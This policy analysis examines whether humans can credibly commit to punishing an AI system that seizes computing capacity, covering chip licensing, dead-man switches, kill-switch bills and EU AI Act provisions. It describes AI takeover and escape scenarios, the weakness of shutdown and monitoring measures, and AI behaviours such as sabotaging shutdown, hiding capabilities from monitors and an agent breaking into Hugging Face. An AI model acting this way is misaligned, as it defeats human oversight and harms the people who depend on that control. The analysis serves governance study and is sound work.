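If an AI system's chips need a licence that expires unless humans renew it, the system is punished by default and humans have to act to spare it. This could matter if officials are deadlocked or out of contact. But officials who are in contact and would rather leave a seizure unpunished can renew the licence, so it becomes part of a commitment device only if something also stops them from renewing it.

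Many proposals in the literature would leave that choice to people. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing "a controllable pause button". Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments could use it once they had the political will, whereas a commitment device has to work when that will is missing.

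Petrie and colleagues come closer with "binding commitments". An owner could place chips under rules that the owner cannot cancel for a fixed period, and could prove to others that the rules are in force. They mainly intend this for states making promises to each other about AI development, but a government could in principle also use it to bind itself to punish an AI system.

They see an advantage in such rules over punishment, because a rule on the chip prevents a violation directly, without anyone having to find and punish the violator. This is a problem for automatic punishment on a chip. If the chip can recognise the forbidden act in time, it can usually block it, leaving nothing to punish. If it cannot, someone outside has to judge what happened, and may prefer not to punish it. Automatic punishment on the chip seems useful mainly for acts that a machine can recognise only after they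 have succeeded, and it is not clear how many such acts there are.

Another way to make renewal harder is to require several signatures. Petrie suggests this in both papers to protect against stolen keys, but it also lets any single authority stop the chips by refusing to sign. Suppose five authorities must all sign, and each independently has a 9% chance of refusing after a seizure. The chance that at least one refuses is then about 38%, which is enough to deter in the retaliation game. If they all relied on the same advice and made the same decision, the chance would be only 9%. Each authority could also stop the chips for reasons unrelated to anything the AI system had done.

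An informal proposal applies a similar idea to kill switches, giving developers, executives, board members and political leaders remote access to them. The American and Chinese governments might also hold switches for each other's leading AI companies. The more people hold a switch, the more likely it is that someone would be willing to use one. But the proposal is mostly about leverage over companies, since any holder could threaten to shut down a developer that ignored safety concerns, and the stronger threat to the AI system is only a side effect.

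Another approach is to make the penalty less harmful to humans. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset", a short list of things that a chip may do even without a licence, such as running a model that authorities have approved as safe. If an approved model could take over freight and payments, the threat might become a warning, because humans would lose less by carrying it out. But authorities could not reliably withdraw their approval later, and a model's dangers may become apparent only long after its release.

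### How far the hardware has come

In 2024, Petrie thought manufacturers might be able to add licensing to existing chips within a year through firmware (the software built into a device), and that more secure hardware could follow in two to four years. As of April 2026, the secure version was still a research project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and lists hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing among those that require research and development. Licensing that only requires owners to report to a regulator is possible now, but it does not stop a chip.

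According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, firmware is very unlikely to be secure against states, although security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help. Secure hardware also has to be manufactured as designed. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique provides sufficient protection against someone altering a chip during design or production.

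Even if every new chip required a licence, older chips would keep working without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts a substantial transition period in which a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity lies outside any such licensing system. During that period, the threat would cover only part of the capacity an AI system might use.

### Devices meant to deter

Most work on chip licences is about export controls, treaties and the ability to halt AI development. The proposals that explicitly aim to deter an AI system are informal and untested.

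One proposal is to implant dead-man switches in randomly selected people before a vastly more capable AI exists. If one of these people died in a way that is unlikely in ordinary life but likely if an AI were killing people, the switch would set off nuclear bombs, electromagnetic weapons or something else very destructive. The idea is that keeping everyone alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, so a modest expected loss would be enough to make it do so.

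In terms of the retaliation game, this assumes that an AI would gain little from defiance, which would lower the probability of punishment needed to deter it. But an AI might gain a lot from taking the land, energy and materials that people use. The switches would also have to distinguish an attack by an AI from a war or an epidemic, and if they fired, they would kill many of the people they were supposed to protect.

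Another proposal assumes that people can act freely only before such an AI exists. Developers would give the AI a strong preference for its own survival, or for something else that is easy to threaten, and connect dead-man switches to whatever it valued. People would then give up the ability to change the arrangement, so that the AI could not trick or coerce them into dismantling it. One objection is that anyone who could reliably give an AI a preference for survival could presumably give it a preference for not killing people. The reply to this in the proposal is that survival is easier to specify, which may be right. But a strong preference for survival also gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off for ordinary repairs, so the proposal would add to the danger it is meant to control.

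*AI Takeover Failsafes*, an informal web table of 16 measures, includes hardware that destroys itself when it stops receiving human authorisation. The table describes this as a strong deterrent, because an AI system that wanted to keep running would have to protect the people who authorise it. It also predicts that triggering the hardware would make logistics, medical devices, finance and communications fail at once. These are the compiler's judgments and are not based on experiments.

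### Last-resort options and the harm they would do

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines more drastic measures. It considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The paper does not cover ways to deter or persuade an AI. It treats the measures as attempts to disable the AI, but they also indicate what a threat of punishment on this scale would involve.

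The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads detonated in space would produce pulses that could damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. People could lose the electricity, communications and computers they would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do to real infrastructure without setting one off.

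Shutting down the global internet would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety, military functions and the systems that run critical infrastructure. The United States probably could not do it alone, because the internet has few central points of failure. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

The third option is to release narrow AI programs against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread between computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would find the AI and delete it. These would do less damage to infrastructure, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work. But they are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

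Such threats are hard to believe without a commitment device because carrying them out would also harm people. Vermeer argues that a pulse attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to achieve its objectives more than it hurt humanity's efforts to survive. Officials would have to make that judgment during the crisis, and might well hold back.

A commitment device could overcome their reluctance, but it would not make the attack more effective, and Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. An AI system deciding whether to comply would have to consider both the chance that the device fires and the chance that the attack hurts it. If the device were certain to fire but the attack had only a 30% chance of hurting the AI, the threat would still fall short of the 36% needed for deterrence in the retaliation game. Humans would then have committed themselves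 to a catastrophe without deterring the AI.

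## Does any law make the shutdown of an AI system automatic?

No law appears to make the shutdown of an AI system automatic. The best-known American and British proposals would require companies to keep a means of stopping an AI system, but would let officials decide whether to use it. The European Union's AI Act does mandate shutdown, but only when the organisation using a system has reason to think the system is dangerous.

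### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill, H.R. 9917, would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. As introduced in the U.S. Congress, it covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall by rule require" these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down entirely. The companies would also have 15 days to report any "covered incident" they became aware of. The bill defines four kinds:

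- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

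The examples of loss of control include a system that changes its safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without authorisation. The seizure in the retaliation game would probably qualify even if it hurt nobody. These events don't count if they happen during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing.

If the secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary "may order" the company to take action proportionate to the incident. That action could be a full shutdown or the suspension of a single account. The secretary can therefore hold back at two points, first when deciding whether an incident occurred and then when choosing a response. The bill does not change the payoffs that make it tempting to leave a seizure unpunished.

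The mandatory duties begin once the secretary has issued an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify this, and the secretary must send Congress a report explaining the order. But the bill requires no such report from a secretary who finds that an incident occurred and does nothing. It also exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, and this exemption would presumably cover most incident reports. These rules offer some protection against arbitrary shutdowns, but they make inaction the easier choice and hide it from voters who might punish it, whereas a commitment device would need to make inaction harder and visible to voters.

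After an order, the system stays off by default. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but asking does not suspend the order, and the request is automatically denied if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also seek review in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system, so a secretary who regretted the shutdown could presumably lift the order at any time.

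The secretary may fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, after notice and a hearing. That is far more than the smallest companies covered take in, which is about $1.4 million a day ($500 million a year). But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would take in more than the maximum fine each day, so it might prefer to keep the system running and pay. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

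A less conspicuous provision may do more to make the threat of shutdown credible. In writing the rules, the secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but could leave this requirement out. If freight and payments could continue on a backup, shutting down the main system would harm humans less, and they might be more willing to go through with the shutdown.

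#### Would the bill have covered the incident behind it?

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to that incident, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied, because the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

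The testing exclusion may be the smaller obstacle, since one can argue that breaking into another company's computers is no longer part of any test. The revenue condition is harder to overcome. Read literally, it requires the company to have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. A model that is unreleased or was released this year earned nothing last year, so if "such technology" means the particular system, the bill would not cover the newest and probably most capable models. The secretary could correct this, because the bill calls for annual updates to its definitions of the companies and technology covered.

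#### Where the bill stands

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk lists at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, including two Republicans, and no roll-call votes. Rep. Ted Lieu has pressed for quick passage since the summer, and in August he cited continuing hacks by AI agents as the reason for urgency (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November. He wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If there is none, he will have to reintroduce the bill.

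His party will then be in a stronger position. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support for mandatory kill switches in both parties, but thinks that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. "Mandatory" here refers to having a switch, not to when anyone must use it.

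#### A default that works the other way

Under another American bill, a developer could automatically release an AI model if the government missed its deadline for reviewing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill, the American AI Security Act, which was introduced on 10 November 2026. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review powerful models before their release, with a possible extension of another 30.

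This default favours the developer, but a shutdown law could reverse it by suspending a system as soon as its developer reported a covered incident, and keeping it suspended unless the secretary signed a public order to restart it. Officials could still leave a seizure unpunished, but they would have to do so openly. The developer would have a strong reason not to report the incident, so the government would need another way to learn of it.

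### The British proposals

In Britain, the debate has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, new clause 12, whose text appears in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Shutdown under the clause would be discretionary at two stages. Ministers "may" make regulations that give the Secretary of State the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them, and the Secretary of State could then decide whether to use it.

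The trigger is an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems have been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could involve large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The trigger applies whether or not the AI system acted autonomously, so a system could lose its data centre over something a human criminal made it do. This makes the trigger unsuitable for deterring AI systems in particular.

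Sobel's clause goes into more detail than the American bill about preparing for a shutdown and recovering from it. The regulations would have to require data-centre operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and failing to comply would be a criminal offence. After a shutdown, a data centre could not resume work until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. If officials used the clause's enforcement powers to close an operator's premises or turn off its systems, the operator could apply to the High Court for relief, and the court could order compensation.

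The conditions for restarting make a shutdown harder to reverse, but they probably also make officials more reluctant to order one. Suppose these conditions kept freight and payments stopped for an extra month in the retaliation game, lowering the human payoff from punishing from 1 to 0. The gap between punishing and letting the seizure pass would grow from 3 to 4. Making a penalty more durable without making it mandatory can therefore weaken a threat. The Secretary of State would also have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, but not after deciding against one. The American bill likewise places the duty to explain on officials who act.

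Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported the clause, but that the government had not endorsed it. The House of Commons debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a shutdown power in the House of Lords, so the bill evidently arrived there without one.

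His amendment would have given ministers emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and, in a national security emergency, data centres. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) quotes him calling them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. The government rejected the amendment. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at a data analytics company, the government's reasons were that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

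#### What the government proposed instead

The government had already tabled a different power, "vendor-related directions", which appears in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated 4 September. A minister could use it when an organisation that provides essential services relies on a supplier's product in a way that endangers national security. The minister "may give a direction" to remove, disable or modify the product, and the organisation "must comply". A minister could probably use this power to make an electricity company disconnect an AI system, but the system would keep running elsewhere.

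Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Even on that reading, the clause would let ministers investigate but would not require anyone to shut anything down.

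Ministers also promised stronger protections that month. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complaining that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The bill was still in the House of Lords at the time.

### California's vetoed bill

California had come closer to a precommitment two years earlier with Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down fully. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan stating the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and to follow that plan as written. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that did not.

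This might have worked as a commitment device if a developer had written a precise trigger. But the developer would have chosen the trigger, which could have been vague, and could have changed the plan later. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of use, and could give the public a false sense of security. California's narrower 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a shutdown capability.

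### What the European Union has enacted

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with shutdowns in several places. TechRadar notes that Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, contains no "red button" and relies on continuous testing, security and incident reporting. But Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This shutdown power is again discretionary rather than automatic, because the Article says the Commission "may" make the request.

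The rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some used to run critical infrastructure, are stricter. Article 14 requires that a person be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when it is used as instructed, "shall suspend the use of that system". It can be fined if it does not. Under Article 79, if national authorities find that a risky system breaks the rules and its operator fails to correct this in time, they must take "appropriate" measures to restrict or withdraw it. The obligations for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

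Article 26 mandates shutdown, and the fine penalises the choice to keep a dangerous system running. In the retaliation game, the fine could make the threat credible if it exceeded the 3 points that the decision-maker would lose by shutting the system down. But the organisation that has to recognise the danger also depends on the system. It could tell itself that a seizure of computing capacity was a technical fault, and a regulator might need months to show otherwise. Because the article was written for safety rather than punishment, the organisation could presumably switch the system back on once an engineer had removed the risk, even if the system had already achieved its goal.

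| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Is a shutdown mandatory? | Who bears the penalty | How it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | No, but the company must obey an order | The company, up to $20 million a day | By the secretary or a court |
| Sobel's new clause 12 (proposal) | Reasonable belief that AI contributed to a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | No | The data-centre operator, through criminal law | After an incident report and preventive steps, or by the High Court |
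| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | The developer | Only if the plan requires it | The developer, through a lawsuit | By the developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of a provider's duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | No | The provider, through fines | By the Commission or the EU courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk | The organisation using it | Yes | That organisation, through fines | No procedure stated |

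In every row the legal penalty falls on an organisation, so it reaches the AI system only indirectly.

### The dispute over kill-switch laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected to the American bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. He considers a government switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". An "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 did not succeed, partly because of similar fears about free speech and because central control would create a single point of failure.

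The sponsors do not seem to have answered Thierer directly, but their earlier announcement of the bill addresses some of the same points. It quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who compares shutdown systems to the brakes that allow cars to go fast and predicts that developers who have them will win more customers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. That seems a good reason to require the capability, whatever one thinks of the emergency power, but it does not address Thierer's point about speed. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, which supports his point, since the AI system in the earlier licensing example needed only seven days to achieve its goal.

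The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu also claims that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking capabilities. If that is right, American officials have already stopped commercially important systems without a special statute, which makes it somewhat more believable that they would use a discretionary power. But they acted out of worry about what the models could do, not to punish them for something they had done, and the country did not depend on those models for its freight and payments.

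An official with discretion to order a shutdown can abuse it, as Thierer fears, by using it against a company that has displeased the government and sparing one that has not. A mandate with a precise trigger would leave less room for favouritism, but it would also prevent an honest official from holding back when the trigger was plainly a mistake. The American bill gives officials discretion, which is reasonable if the aim is to handle emergencies well, but it leaves the threat against the AI system no more credible than the official's willingness to act.

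The objection that national laws stop at the border matters more for deterrence. Thierer raises it about Chinese systems, and the British government raised it about models built abroad. Suppose the AI system in the retaliation game could keep a copy running in another country, so that a shutdown left it with a payoff of 0 instead of −5. The probability of punishment needed to deter it would rise from 36% to 67%. If the copy left the system with a payoff of 2 or more after a shutdown, even a certain shutdown would not deter it.

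## Do institutions carry out penalties they have bound themselves to?

A law that ordered officials to shut down an AI system would bind them only if the legislature left it in force and someone carried it out. Governments have for decades written rules to bind their own future actions. Some of the resulting penalties took effect on schedule, but legislatures postponed or rewrote others. For a quarter of a century, European governments threatened one another with fines for excessive deficits, but nobody paid one.

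### Time inconsistency and the flood plain

The standard account of time inconsistency comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which considers a government that does not want houses in a flood plain. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would not settle there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People can predict this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

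The government in this example isn't short-sighted. It weighs the future correctly at every step and still gets a worse result than a fixed rule would have given it. To see why, let *x*₁ be what people do first, *x*₂ what they do next, *π*₂ the government's later policy, and *S* the value of the outcome to society. A government that chooses *π*₂ late takes *x*₁ as given. A government that could fix *π*₂ at the start would also count

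(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected policy on people's first decision, multiplied by the value of a change in that decision. Choosing the policy late gives the best result only if the term is zero. In the retaliation game, the term corresponds to the 6 points that humans gain when the prospect of punishment leads the AI to comply instead of seizing. After a seizure, humans can no longer gain those points, so the points are no longer a reason to punish.

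Governments do keep some promises that they later have reason to break. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose abolishing patents for that reason. Governments probably keep this promise partly because patent holders can go to court, whereas hardly anyone has a stake in suing to stop a levee.

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* adds that the public learns what to expect from policymakers by studying their past actions. An AI system could study the same record.

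### Can a society bind itself?

In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who used the story to explain why kings tell their judges to ignore even a royal order that breaks established law. Many later writers have described constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself.

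Jon Elster, a political theorist, once argued that a society can bind itself much as a person can, but he withdrew much of that claim in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay published in Spanish translation. A person can use an outside institution, for example by putting an inheritance into a certificate that no bank will cash for a year. A society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its word, except international bodies with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund. Constitutions usually make change difficult rather than impossible. When India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, for example, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution.

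Elster also argues that much apparent self-binding binds someone else. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The legislators had good reason to want this, because Louis XVI had massed soldiers around them two years earlier, but the king had no part in the decision. Similarly, a 51% majority that expects to lose support can write its policy into a constitution that only a 67% majority can amend. Elster allows exceptions, such as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which deliberately created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

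This is a problem for the retaliation game, which treats "humans" as one player. A legislature that passed a shutdown mandate could repeal it after a seizure, for the same reason that an individual official would want to ignore it. It would have more success binding a minister it distrusted. It could also slow its successors. In Norway, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and a later one must adopt it. A similar rule for repealing a shutdown mandate would only have to delay repeal until the punishment had taken place.

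### Raising the cost of backing down

*Demonstrating Restraint* takes two ways of making a pledge believable from the political scientist James Fearon. Tying hands means ensuring that a party will lose more if it later breaks the pledge, for instance by announcing the pledge in public. A sunk cost is a loss the party takes immediately, whatever it does afterwards, which persuades others by showing how much the party cares.

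Sunk costs do little to commit humans to punishment in the retaliation game. If humans spend 2 points on a shutdown centre, they get 2 instead of 4 when they let a seizure pass and −1 instead of 1 when they punish it, so they still let it pass. The spending could help only by revealing something about them. Suppose the AI system does not know whether it faces an ordinary government or a resolute one, which would get 5 from punishing and so would punish without any device. Persuading the AI to comply is worth 5 points to the resolute government (10 instead of 5) and 6 points to the ordinary one (10 instead of 4). The ordinary government would therefore be willing to spend as much as the resolute one would to prove itself, and the AI would learn nothing from the spending. *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches a similar conclusion about states that promise not to abuse a decisive advantage in AI,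 because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from appearing restrained. A sunk cost could still signal resolve if resolute governments also valued compliance more than ordinary ones did.

Tying hands is more promising because a penalty of more than 3 points for backing down makes punishing the better choice. But the paper describes a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that looks large today may be too small once AI has changed what is at stake. Suppose humans set the penalty at 4, and the country then becomes so dependent on the AI system that punishing it would leave them with −5 instead of 1. Before the penalty, letting a seizure pass would now be worth 9 points more than punishing it, so a penalty of 4 would no longer be enough. The paper's "type shift problem" is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change between the pledge and the decision.

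Public pledges also depend on an audience that wants them kept. According to the paper, American voters probably would not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the country seemed to benefit. Voters might likewise be grateful to a government that failed to punish an AI system if their freight and payments were still running.

The paper's alternative is for a state to place assets in escrow, which it forfeits if it breaks its commitment and recovers otherwise. An escrow held abroad would also provide the outside enforcer that Elster found missing. But the sum would have to outweigh the gain from reneging, and rapid AI-driven growth could make even a large sum trivial.

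### Automatic budget cuts in the United States

In 1985 the US Congress set annual limits on the federal deficit, which were to fall to zero by 1991. If forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion above the limit, spending cuts would follow automatically, half of them in defence. Congress made this procedure, known as sequestration, crude so that its members would prefer to agree on a budget of their own.

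The first cuts, worth $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. In July the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the law could not give the final decision to the comptroller general, because Congress could remove him. Congress voted to confirm the cuts anyway. In 1987 it passed a new version that gave the decision to the president's budget office but postponed the deadline for balancing the budget to 1993. That winter it cancelled a $23 billion round of cuts after reaching a budget deal.

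A forecast triggered the cuts, so politicians could avoid them with optimistic assumptions and accounting tricks. In 1989, for example, Congress moved a military payday into the previous fiscal year. By the autumn of 1990 the law required cuts of more than $80 billion, and Congress replaced the deficit limits with different rules. The deficit that year was $221 billion, more than twice the revised limit.

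Congress tried again in 2011. It gave a bipartisan committee until November to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. Half the cuts would again fall on defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and much of the rest on domestic programmes that Democrats valued. The committee failed. President Barack Obama said in an election debate in October 2012 that the cuts "will not happen", and Congress delayed them by two months. They began on 1 March 2013, at about $85 billion for that year.

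The automatic cuts took effect, but the threat of them had failed to frighten the parties into an agreement, which was its purpose. Congress then began to soften the cuts. When air traffic controllers had to take unpaid leave and flights ran late, Congress took less than a week to pass a law letting the aviation agency move money to pay them. From December 2013 onwards, a series of budget deals raised the spending limits.

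### Fines for European deficits

In 1997 the members of the European Union agreed to fine euro countries up to 0.5% of national income if they persistently ran deficits above 3%. Finance ministers had to vote for each step towards a fine. In November 2003 they suspended the procedure against France and Germany. The EU's Court of Justice annulled part of that decision the following year, and in 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

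After the debt crisis, the EU adopted rules in 2011 that reversed the default, so that a fine recommended by the European Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. In 2016, ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed.

The new voting rule had taken away the ministers' easiest way to block a fine, but the Commission still had to recommend one, and it was as reluctant as they were. An interviewer asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, that year why France had been given more time to meet its targets, and he answered that it was because "it is France".

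### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council designed a stronger default for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Its Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions but let any country in the agreement notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but under this arrangement, known as snapback, they could not use their vetoes to stop the old ones from returning.

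Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was violating the 2015 nuclear deal. On 19 September, a resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted won only four of the Council's 15 votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also won four. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

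Snapback still left important choices to governments. Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment since 2019, but the European countries waited to start the process until less than two months before their right to restore the sanctions expired. The United States had tried to start it in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, but failed because most Council members held that it no longer had the right. In 2025 Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so only some countries treated the penalty as legally in force.

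The threat also did not keep Iran within the limits. This was not an entirely fair test, because the United States had restored its own sanctions in 2018, removing much of what Iran gained by complying.

### Why some penalties took effect

| Penalty | What had to happen for it to take effect | What would stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cuts under the 1985 law and its 1987 revision | A forecast above the limit | A new law | Cuts in 1986, then cancellations and looser limits |
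| US cuts under the 2011 law | The failure of a committee to agree | A new law | Cuts from March 2013, later eased |
| EU deficit fines before 2011 | Votes by finance ministers | Too few votes | No fines |
| EU deficit fines under the 2011 rules | A recommendation by the Commission | A large majority of ministers | Fines set at zero in 2016 |
| UN sanctions on Iran | Notice from one country in the agreement | A Council resolution without a veto | Sanctions restored in September 2025 |

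The penalties took effect when they would proceed by default and opponents needed a new decision to stop them. Some of the people who could block that decision also had to prefer the penalty, or at least find it tolerable. In 2013 many Republicans in Congress preferred the cuts to the tax increases Obama wanted in exchange for cancelling them. In 2025 the United States, Britain and France all wanted the sanctions back. They were also punishing someone else, which fits Elster's suspicion that people in politics mostly bind others.

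The size of the penalty also mattered. Congress let the 1986 cuts of about 1% of federal spending stand, but it changed the law when it faced cuts several times larger.

None of this helps much in the retaliation game as it stands. Every human in the game would rather leave a seizure unpunished, so nobody given a veto over the rescue would use it. The device would need a veto holder with different payoffs, such as a competing AI company or a region whose freight did not depend on the system.

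These cases probably make automatic penalties look less effective than they are, because a penalty that deters every violation is never imposed and attracts less attention than one that is.

### Company pledges to pause

AI companies have also made precommitments in frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards a developer intends to have in place before it builds or releases more capable models. A pause under such a policy restrains the company rather than punishing an AI system, and the trigger is usually a model's capabilities rather than its past actions. But the commitment problem is the same, because pausing hurts the company that promised to do it.

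The best-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy that the AI company Anthropic adopted in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

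Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but describes it as likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new version. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by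 its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much.

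This looks like time inconsistency. The company gave up little by making the pledge in 2023, when the trigger was remote, and withdrew it as the trigger came closer. Karnofsky, however, thinks a unilateral commitment to pause was never a good idea, and he has very little confidence that he could specify in advance when a pause would be right.

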